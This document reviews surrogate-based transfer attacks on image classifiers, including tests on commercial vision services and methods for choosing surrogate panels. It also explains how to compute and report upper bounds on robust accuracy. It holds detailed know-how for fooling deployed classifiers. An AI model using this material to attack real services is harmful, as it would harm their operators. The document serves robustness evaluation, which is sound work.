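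According to Amazon's documentation, its service trained a multinomial logistic regression, so the 96.19% comes from a surrogate and a target in the same linear family. In the laboratory, at the same budget, adversarial images transferred between separately trained logistic regressions at a similar rate, more than 94% of the time. The Amazon result doesn't show that a linear surrogate suits a convolutional target. In the laboratory, at a slightly smaller budget, images made with logistic regression fooled a convolutional target less than 38.27% of the time.

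The Amazon test gives modest support for matching the family. With 800 labels, the logistic regression surrogate, which matched the target's family, was nine points better than the deep network. With 2,000 or 6,400 labels, the two were within 0.4 points of each other, which is about the sampling error. Both were so close to 100% by then that any remaining advantage from matching would have been hard to see.

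As far as Papernot and colleagues knew, Google had not disclosed its model type. They suspected a shallow model, partly because adding adversarial images to the training data didn't protect the classifier. Adversarial images made with a new surrogate still fooled the retrained classifier 94.2% of the time after three rounds of surrogate training and 100% after six. The classifier's 92% accuracy on clean images also fits a linear model, since the linear SVM that Xue and colleagues trained on MNIST reached 91.7%. But a network could also score 92% if the automated service trained it poorly.

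The Google results wouldn't clearly rank the surrogate families even if the target's model type were known. Logistic regression led by four points with 800 labels and by six with 2,000, but trailed by five with 6,400. Which family looked better depended on the amount and method of surrogate training.

### Three convolutional designs on four services

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of hosted image classifiers described here, and it tested services that came already trained. The researchers sent perturbed images to Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. The two tasks were recognising ten kinds of object from ImageNet and classifying the gender of people in photographs, which Google's service didn't offer. For each task, the researchers started with 200 images and tested 180 combinations of surrogate, training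 method and attack. Attacks with a fixed budget could change each pixel value by at most 0.1 (an ℓ∞ limit), or about 25 of 255 steps, which left some visible noise.

Mao and colleagues concluded that no architecture family dominated. Their surrogates were Inception V3, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, which they treated as separate families, but all three are convolutional. The finding therefore doesn't cover transformers, logistic regression or fully connected networks.

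The study indicates why a very small network would be a doubtful surrogate for photographs. Mao and colleagues considered a two-layer network, the most complex surrogate Demontis and colleagues had used on digits, but ruled it out because it reached only about 15% accuracy on the ten object classes, where guessing would give 10%.

Depth had no consistent effect. ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers worked equally well on the object task, but on gender the 18-layer network was about two points better than the 50-layer one. Among VGG networks, the 16-layer version caused 7.8 points more errors than the 11-layer one, while the 13- and 19-layer versions were no better than the 11-layer one. The study doesn't report repeated training runs for each depth, so the 16-layer network's advantage may come from that particular training run rather than its depth.

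The service and the attack mattered much more than the surrogate's depth. In a regression on the ResNet results for objects, differences between services explained 64% of the variation in error rates. Adding the surrogate's training and the choice of attack raised this to 90%, and adding depth left it unchanged.

Mao and colleagues also tried perturbations that used no gradients. They moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1 at random, drawing new patterns until one fooled the surrogate or they had tried 1,000. The table compares the error rates on the object task with those of ordinary attacks. The two FGSM columns are approximate because they come from adding the separate effects of service, attack and surrogate in the study's regressions.

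| Service | ResNet surrogates, average over nine attacks | FGSM, pretrained ResNet | FGSM, VGG-16 | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 29% | 45% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 25% | 42% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 13% | 29% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 12% | 30% | 25.4% |

Random patterns caused more errors on all four services than FGSM attacks computed on a ResNet. An analyst with only the ResNet would have obtained a tighter estimate by using the patterns instead of the model's gradients. The researchers selected the patterns for fooling the surrogate, so they aren't a pure noise control, but the result suggests that much of the measured error came from general damage to the images.

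The estimates also depended heavily on which convolutional surrogate the analyst used, so advice to pick a convolutional network would leave much of the result undecided. Under FGSM, VGG-16 caused 16 to 18 points more errors than a pretrained ResNet on every service. Mao and colleagues based their conclusion about architecture on a comparison across all the attacks, which can hide an advantage under one of them.

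A more accurate surrogate wasn't reliably better. Pretraining on ImageNet raised the surrogates' accuracy by roughly five points, but it reduced errors on the object task by about two points and increased them on the gender task by one to two points. Mao and colleagues concluded that finding a good surrogate takes trial and error, and they describe nearly all their findings as correlational.

### Smaller tests since 2022

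No later study seems to have compared surrogates on this scale. Recent papers on new attacks tend to include only a brief additional test on hosted services. For example, *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) lists commercial cloud services as one of several kinds of target for a new attack method.

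*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to attack the image-search services of Google, Baidu, Taobao and JD. The attack worked best on Baidu, with a success rate of up to 84%. The paper suggests that Baidu's model may be more similar to CLIP, but outsiders can't check this. According to the paper, Baidu classifies the whole image, while the other three use a system that locates objects in it. That difference, or a generally weaker classifier at Baidu, could explain the result just as well.

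A comparison between services changes the target but keeps the same surrogate, as in a row of a transfer matrix. Testing several surrogates on one service, with the same images and scoring rule, shows which gives the lowest robustness estimate, but not why. A convolutional surrogate might give a lower estimate than a transformer because the service is also convolutional, or because that surrogate works well against almost any target.

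### How scoring and clean errors distort the rate

A digit classifier returns one of ten labels, but a general image service returns several labels from its own vocabulary, each with a confidence score. For a photograph of a baseball, AWS returned "Sports" at 91.7%, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%. Scoring only the top label would count this response as an error.

Mao and colleagues instead looked at each service's answers to the clean images and listed the labels they would accept for each class. They counted an error when no acceptable label scored above a threshold, which they set at 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for Baidu and Aliyun. Leaving out valid labels inflates the error rate, and accepting overly broad ones, such as "Sports" for a baseball, lowers it.

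The choice of measure can change which service looks more robust. Aliyun had the lowest average error rate, at 6.4%. But 9.7% of its responses contained the wrong class that the surrogate had predicted, compared with 2.9% for Baidu, whose error rate was three times as high. The rankings can differ because one response can contain both the right label and the wrong one. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these results.

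*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) scored attacks on Baidu by how often the top label was wrong and by how often the correct label was missing from the top five. The second rate can never be higher than the first, so comparing two studies requires knowing which measure each one used. The test had only 60 images, so the new attack's reported advantage of at least 5% over other methods could amount to three images.

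Scoring mistakes also weaken transfer accuracy as an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because the bound is guaranteed only when both use the same definition of a correct answer. If the scoring rejects answers that a person would accept, measured transfer accuracy can fall below the worst-case accuracy under the person's definition.

Errors on unaltered images can also distort a comparison between services. Suppose one service is 80% accurate on unaltered images and another is 50% accurate, and an attack lowers both to 40% without correcting any earlier errors. Both then have the same error rate, but the attack has changed half of the first service's correct answers and only a fifth of the second's.

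Counting the classifier's original errors makes much less difference to the MNIST result on Amazon. The classifier was wrong on 7.83% of clean images and 96.19% of perturbed ones. Even if every original error remained, the attack caused errors on 95.9% of the images that had been classified correctly.

A hosted model can also change during a test. Mao and colleagues cite a statement by Amazon that Rekognition continues to learn from new data. If the company updates the model between tests of two surrogates, the effect of the update may look like a difference between the surrogates. Sending the same clean and perturbed images at the start and end of the test can reveal such a change, though identical labels don't prove that the model stayed the same. Once the company replaces a version, outside researchers can no longer repeat the test on it.

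## Choosing surrogates and reporting the estimate

An analyst should attack several different surrogates and count an image as a failure if any of the resulting perturbations fools the target. Published selection methods can help the analyst decide which surrogates to try first. The best-tested method described here, from 2023, favours surrogates whose adversarial images also fool the analyst's other models. A newer proposal compares the inner workings of the surrogate and the target, which requires access that a black-box analyst doesn't have.

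### Selecting by internal similarity

In November 2025, Cox and Bunzel proposed choosing surrogates by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks represent the same images. The tester runs n images through both networks and records the activations, which are the outputs of a layer's units. For each network, an n × n table holds the similarity between the activations for every pair of images. The tester centres both tables so that every row and column averages zero. In its common form, CKA is the cosine between the centred tables K and L:

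$$\mathrm{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

The score is 1 if the same pairs of images are similar in both layers, to the same relative degree, and 0 if the two tables are unrelated. The layers can have different numbers of units, because the size of each table depends only on the number of images. A score for two whole networks combines the scores of their layers.

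Cox and Bunzel recommend more than two surrogates, including at least one with a high CKA similarity to the target (about 0.55 or more) and at least one with a low similarity (about 0.35 or less). Similar surrogates should share many of the target's weaknesses. Dissimilar ones should share fewer, but they may expose weaknesses that the similar ones miss. Ideally the surrogates' weaknesses wouldn't overlap, but Cox and Bunzel consider mapping those weaknesses infeasible, so they use CKA as a stand-in.

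By the geometric argument for panels, though, the best surrogate to add is well aligned with the target and poorly aligned with the other surrogates. Low similarity to the target isn't quite the right criterion, because a badly trained network could count as dissimilar and still contribute nothing.

The thresholds come from *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025), which compared 20 convolutional networks. The CKA scores had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so each threshold is two standard deviations from the mean. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, only about four of the 190 pairs would pass each threshold. Four pairs can include at most eight networks, so most of the 20 would have no sufficiently similar surrogate among the others. Cox and Bunzel do advise adjusting the thresholds to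 the application.

They also propose using regression to turn the results into a risk estimate, but they don't specify the model or its inputs and report no experiments. The closest test is by Klause and Bunzel, who trained a decision tree to predict transfer rates from the similarity score of two networks and the number of layers in each. The tree predicted well for attacks that need no gradients and for the Carlini–Wagner attacks, which use optimisation to find small perturbations.

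Those attacks were easy to predict. Their average transfer rates were 92% to 94%, with a standard deviation of three points between networks, so always guessing 93% would also have been close. Untargeted PGD varied far more, with a mean of 46% and a standard deviation of 19 points, and the tree predicted it less well. No attack's transfer rate correlated consistently with similarity across all the networks. The study therefore gives little reason to expect that CKA can identify the surrogate that gives the tightest estimate.

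Another obstacle is that computing CKA requires access to the target's activations. Anyone with that access can usually compute gradients too, and would get a tighter bound on worst-case accuracy by attacking the target directly. The proposal suits a developer who wants to estimate the risk from outsiders before releasing a model. Cox and Bunzel hope that later measures will use the architecture instead of the activations.

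### Selecting by trial on other models

Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, rank surrogates for a particular target and image. They judge a surrogate by how large a perturbation it needs. An attack on the surrogate supplies a direction, and they find the shortest step in that direction that fools the target. If D is the average ℓ2 length of the perturbations, the surrogate's score is

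$$T = \frac{D_{\text{query}} - D_{\text{surrogate}}}{D_{\text{query}} - D_{\text{direct}}}$$

where D_direct comes from white-box attacks on the target and D_query from attacks that use 2,000 queries per image and no surrogate. A score of 1 means that the surrogate is as good as direct access, and a negative score means that it is worse than no surrogate at all.

Measuring T requires white-box access to the target, so an analyst needs another way to predict which surrogate will score well. Maho and colleagues multiply two quantities that are available without it:

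$$\mathrm{FiT}(s, t, x) = \mathrm{ModSim}(s, t) \times \mathrm{TransQ}(s, x)$$

ModSim measures how closely the classes predicted by surrogate s and target t are related on 200 ordinary images. TransQ uses the analyst's other models as stand-ins for the target. Its simpler version is 1 divided by the average size of the step that fools those models in the direction computed on s for image x.

The researchers tested the method on 48 ImageNet classifiers and 100 images. For each target, they excluded surrogates of the same design, such as smaller versions of the target. The table gives the average T for the diverse-inputs attack. The last column is for a single attack that fools three surrogates jointly.

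| How the surrogates were chosen | One surrogate | Three surrogates combined |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| ModSim only | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| TransQ only | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| FiT | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Best possible choice | 0.52 | 0.72 |

TransQ alone did almost as well as FiT, so an analyst can get most of the benefit without querying the target. Agreement on ordinary images was a weaker guide to choosing a surrogate. Combining three random surrogates worked about as well as carefully choosing one. More surrogates didn't always improve a combined attack. Against one target, three surrogates chosen with FiT scored 0.56, while 20 random ones scored 0.47.

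Surrogates of the target's own design usually scored well when the researchers included them, but EfficientNet-B0, for example, was a better surrogate for a large MixNet than a medium-sized MixNet was. A good surrogate also needed a suitable attack. With plain PGD, surrogates chosen by FiT scored about zero, no better than the query-based attacks.

TransQ favours surrogates that work on models like those in the analyst's collection. Nearly all of the 48 classifiers had ordinary training. If the target may be adversarially trained, the collection should probably include several defended models, although Maho and colleagues didn't test this.

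Another rule selects surrogates only by how much they differ from each other. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) applies this rule to object detectors. The selection starts with the two models whose gradients have the lowest cosine similarity, then repeatedly adds a model that differs from those already chosen. This needs no access to the target, but it could select a useless model just because it is different. An analyst can guard against that by first dropping candidates whose attacks don't transfer to any other model.

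### Retraining the surrogate around one image

A poor initial match should matter less if the analyst corrects the surrogate after each failed attack. *Contract And Conquer* does this separately for every image. Its surrogate is a ResNet-18 trained on the target's labels for the image and its 299 nearest neighbours in a random pool of 10,000. If the attack fails to transfer, the method adds the failed image to the training data with the target's label, retrains the surrogate, and searches a smaller region around that image.

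The paper proves that this succeeds within a fixed number of rounds under certain conditions. Let δ be the initial search radius and t the factor by which the region shrinks. The surrogate must fit every training label with a margin of more than m, and its output must change by at most γ per unit of ℓ∞ distance. The method then succeeds by round n, where

$$n - 1 \ge \frac{\ln(\delta\gamma/m)}{\ln(1/t)}$$

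The proof relies on successive adversarial images getting closer together. Once two successive images are less than m/γ apart, the surrogate must give both the same label, which is the target's label for the earlier image because the surrogate has already learned it. Since the later image fools the surrogate, that label is wrong, so the earlier image must have fooled the target.

The guarantee also requires the attack on the surrogate to succeed in every round. That condition can't hold for an image on which the target is robust, because the theorem would then imply that an adversarial example exists when none does. The guarantee therefore doesn't mean that the method can break every classifier, and a failed run doesn't prove that the target is robust on that image.

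The number of rounds needed for the guarantee may also be impractical. With δ = 0.125 and t = 0.99, as in the experiments, and invented values of γ = 100 and m = 0.1, the formula gives about 480 rounds. On ImageNet, the method was limited to 500 queries per image and used 300 for the initial labels, which leaves about 20 rounds at ten new images per round.

The method found adversarial examples for all 100 test images on both ImageNet targets, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B. When the target returned only labels, the average ℓ∞ perturbation was 0.153 (about 39/255) for ResNet-50 and 0.165 (about 42/255) for ViT-B. Both averages are roughly ten times the 4/255 budget and exceed the stated initial radius, so the 100% success rate doesn't apply to either limit. An analyst should count only the examples within the chosen ε.

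Attacks using the convolutional surrogate needed only slightly larger perturbations for the transformer target than for the convolutional one. But GeoDA, which uses no surrogate, showed the same pattern, with averages of 0.180 and 0.190. The paper didn't test a transformer surrogate, so it doesn't show whether local retraining removes the effect of architecture family.

### Confirming results on the original model

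Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026), in *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, searched for prediction-changing alterations on surrogates but checked every result on the original model. They trained fully connected networks to reproduce the class probabilities of a logistic regression, a decision tree and a random forest for MNIST. For each of 100 test images and each wrong digit, they searched for a small change that would switch the prediction to that digit. Their measure of size favours changes to a few neighbouring pixels, unlike an ordinary norm.

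At the smallest size limit, the search reached 31% of possible wrong digits for a convolutional network, 12% for logistic regression and less than 1% for the random forest. At the largest limit, it reached nearly all of them for the convolutional network, 31% for logistic regression and 3% for the forest. Kuriabov and colleagues concluded that the convolutional network was clearly the least robust.

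The comparison is uneven because the convolutional network was searched directly and the other models were searched through surrogates. Checking each change on the original model removes those that fool only the surrogate, but it can't recover changes that the search on the surrogate missed. The other three models may therefore be less robust than they look. Logistic regression has gradients, so it could have been searched directly too, which would have shown how much the search on its surrogate missed.

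### Using queries to correct or replace a surrogate

An attacker can also use queries to guide the attack itself. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods is Easy*, move an image along a surrogate's gradient and keep the step only if the target's scores move closer to the attack's goal. If no surrogate's gradient helps, they try random combinations of a surrogate's class-score gradients.

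The table gives success rates on 2,000 ImageNet images per target under an ℓ2 limit. The single surrogate was ResNet-152, and the four surrogates were VGG-19, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v2.

| Target | One surrogate, loss gradients only | Four surrogates, loss gradients only | One surrogate, full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 58.55% | 98.65% | 99.90% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.90% | 96.50% | 99.85% |
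| Inception-v3 | 38.25% | 80.20% | 98.60% |

With the full method and one surrogate, the median number of queries was between 4 and 18. The improvement with four surrogates supports using a panel, but those four included close relatives of VGG-16 and ResNet-50. All the models were convolutional, so the results don't show how well a surrogate from another family would work.

Query-based attacks can work without a surrogate. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) divides them into score-based attacks, which use the target's class scores, and decision-based attacks, which need only the top label. Both avoid the need to match a surrogate's architecture to the target's, but they take many more queries than transfer attacks. At 2,000 queries per image, testing 1,000 images takes two million queries, while testing three surrogates at five budgets on the same images takes 15,000.

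### A procedure

The table turns this evidence into a procedure for a convolutional target. No experiment described here tests the procedure as a whole.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Start with an accurate convolutional surrogate and an attack designed for transfer | Tested | Matched surrogates usually did better in the pairwise comparisons, with exceptions |
| Add an adversarially trained surrogate | Tested for defended targets | Attacks barely transferred between the ordinary and the defended ResNet-50 of Wang and colleagues |
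| Add a transformer and a simple convolutional network | Partly tested | Oracle evaluations showed that different surrogates succeed on different images. AlexNet was the best surrogate for 8 of the 14 attacks that Klause and Bunzel ran |
| If there are too many candidates, rank them by transfer to the other models | Tested | Maho and colleagues |
| Repeat at several values of ε | Tested | Gaps between surrogates and rankings of targets changed with ε |
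| Add random noise of the same size | Inferred | Few transfer studies report this control |
| Try every perturbed image on the target and count each image that fails at least once | Proved | Every surrogate gives an upper bound |
| Run a query-based attack on some of the surviving images | Tested separately | Square Attack beat every transfer attack on a defended ResNet-18 |

The analyst should choose test images at random and keep those that the target classifies correctly. If the surrogates also had to classify them correctly, as in some comparisons of models, the test would probably leave out harder images and make the target look safer.

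If an image fails at ε = 4/255, it also counts as a failure at 8/255, because the smaller perturbation is within the larger budget. Carrying failures forward keeps estimated accuracy from rising with ε.

For a defended target, Wang and colleagues suggest a surrogate with relatively few sensitive pixels, because a perturbation spread over many other pixels may be wasted if the target filters or ignores them. They found support for this with purifiers, as weak purifiers were poor surrogates for stronger ones.

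### Counting the failures of a panel

Suppose a convolutional target correctly classifies 1,000 test images, and the analyst attacks it through three surrogates at one budget. The results are invented.

| Surrogate | Images that fool the target | Estimated robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 300 | 70% |
| Small fully connected network | 150 | 85% |
| Logistic regression | 60 | 94% |
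| Any of the three | 340 | 66% |

The rows add up to 510 failures, but many images appear in more than one row. The target fails on 340 distinct images, so its worst-case robust accuracy on this set is at most 66%. The two weaker surrogates found 40 failures that the convolutional network missed.

Averaging the three estimates would give 83%, which is worse than using the convolutional surrogate alone. Adding useless surrogates would also inflate the average. A fourth surrogate that never fooled the target would raise it to 87%, while the panel's estimate would stay at 66%.

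The standard error of the panel's estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.66 \times 0.34}{1000}} \approx 0.015$$

or 1.5 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 63% to 69%, but 63% isn't a lower limit on worst-case robust accuracy, which could be zero. Only the upper limit matters for the bound. Adding 1.645 standard errors gives a one-sided 95% limit of about 68.5% for correctly classified images from the same source.

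This limit holds even if the analyst picked some surrogates after seeing earlier results on the same images, because each of the 340 images has an adversarial example within the budget, however the analyst found it. But the analyst needs fresh images to compare surrogates fairly or to estimate the risk from an attacker who has only this panel.

The panel found failures on 40 more of the 1,000 images than the convolutional surrogate did alone, a gain of 4 points with a margin of about 1.2 points either way. The separate 95% intervals for the two results overlap, but that doesn't rule out a gain, because both results come from the same images and the panel includes every failure found with the convolutional surrogate.

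A query-based attack on a sample of the survivors can show how much the panel missed. If it fools the target on 20 of 100 randomly chosen survivors, about 132 of the 660 would probably fail, which lowers the robustness estimate to about 53%. The analyst should report the 53% estimate separately, because it is extrapolated from a sample, while the 340 failures are a direct count.

### When logistic regression is worth running

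Logistic regression is worth including as a surrogate when it takes little compute, or when the target may be linear. It was a better surrogate than a deep network against Amazon's logistic regression service when labels were scarce. In the invented panel, it may have found some of the 40 extra failures. The analyst can check by removing it and counting the failures again.

Logistic regression can also serve as a warning sign, though this use is inferred from theory and has not been tested. If it fools a supposedly convolutional target about as often as a good convolutional surrogate does, the target may be close to linear, or the perturbation budget may be so large that almost any change fools the target. The noise control helps distinguish between these explanations.

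Logistic regression can be a large model. For 224 by 224 pixel colour images and 1,000 classes, it has about 150 million weights, roughly six times as many as a ResNet-50. None of the experiments described here tests logistic regression as a surrogate for a convolutional ImageNet classifier.

### Wording for a report

A report should call the result an upper bound and give enough detail for readers to recalculate it. The text below adds some invented details to the example:

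> The target correctly classified 1,000 of 1,080 randomly chosen test images. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, at least one attack from a panel of three surrogates fooled it on 340 of those 1,000 images. Its worst-case robust accuracy on these images is therefore at most 66%, or 61% if the 80 original errors also count as failures. For correctly classified images from the same source, the upper limit is about 68.5% with 95% confidence, but true robustness may be much lower. The convolutional surrogate fooled the target on 300 images, the small fully connected network on 150 and logistic regression on 60. Random noise of the same size fooled it on 12, all of them among the 340. The panel did not include a transformer or an adversarially trained model, and the bound may be especially loose if the target is adversarially trained. The appendix lists the surrogates' training data, the attack settings,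 the results at other budgets and the images that failed.
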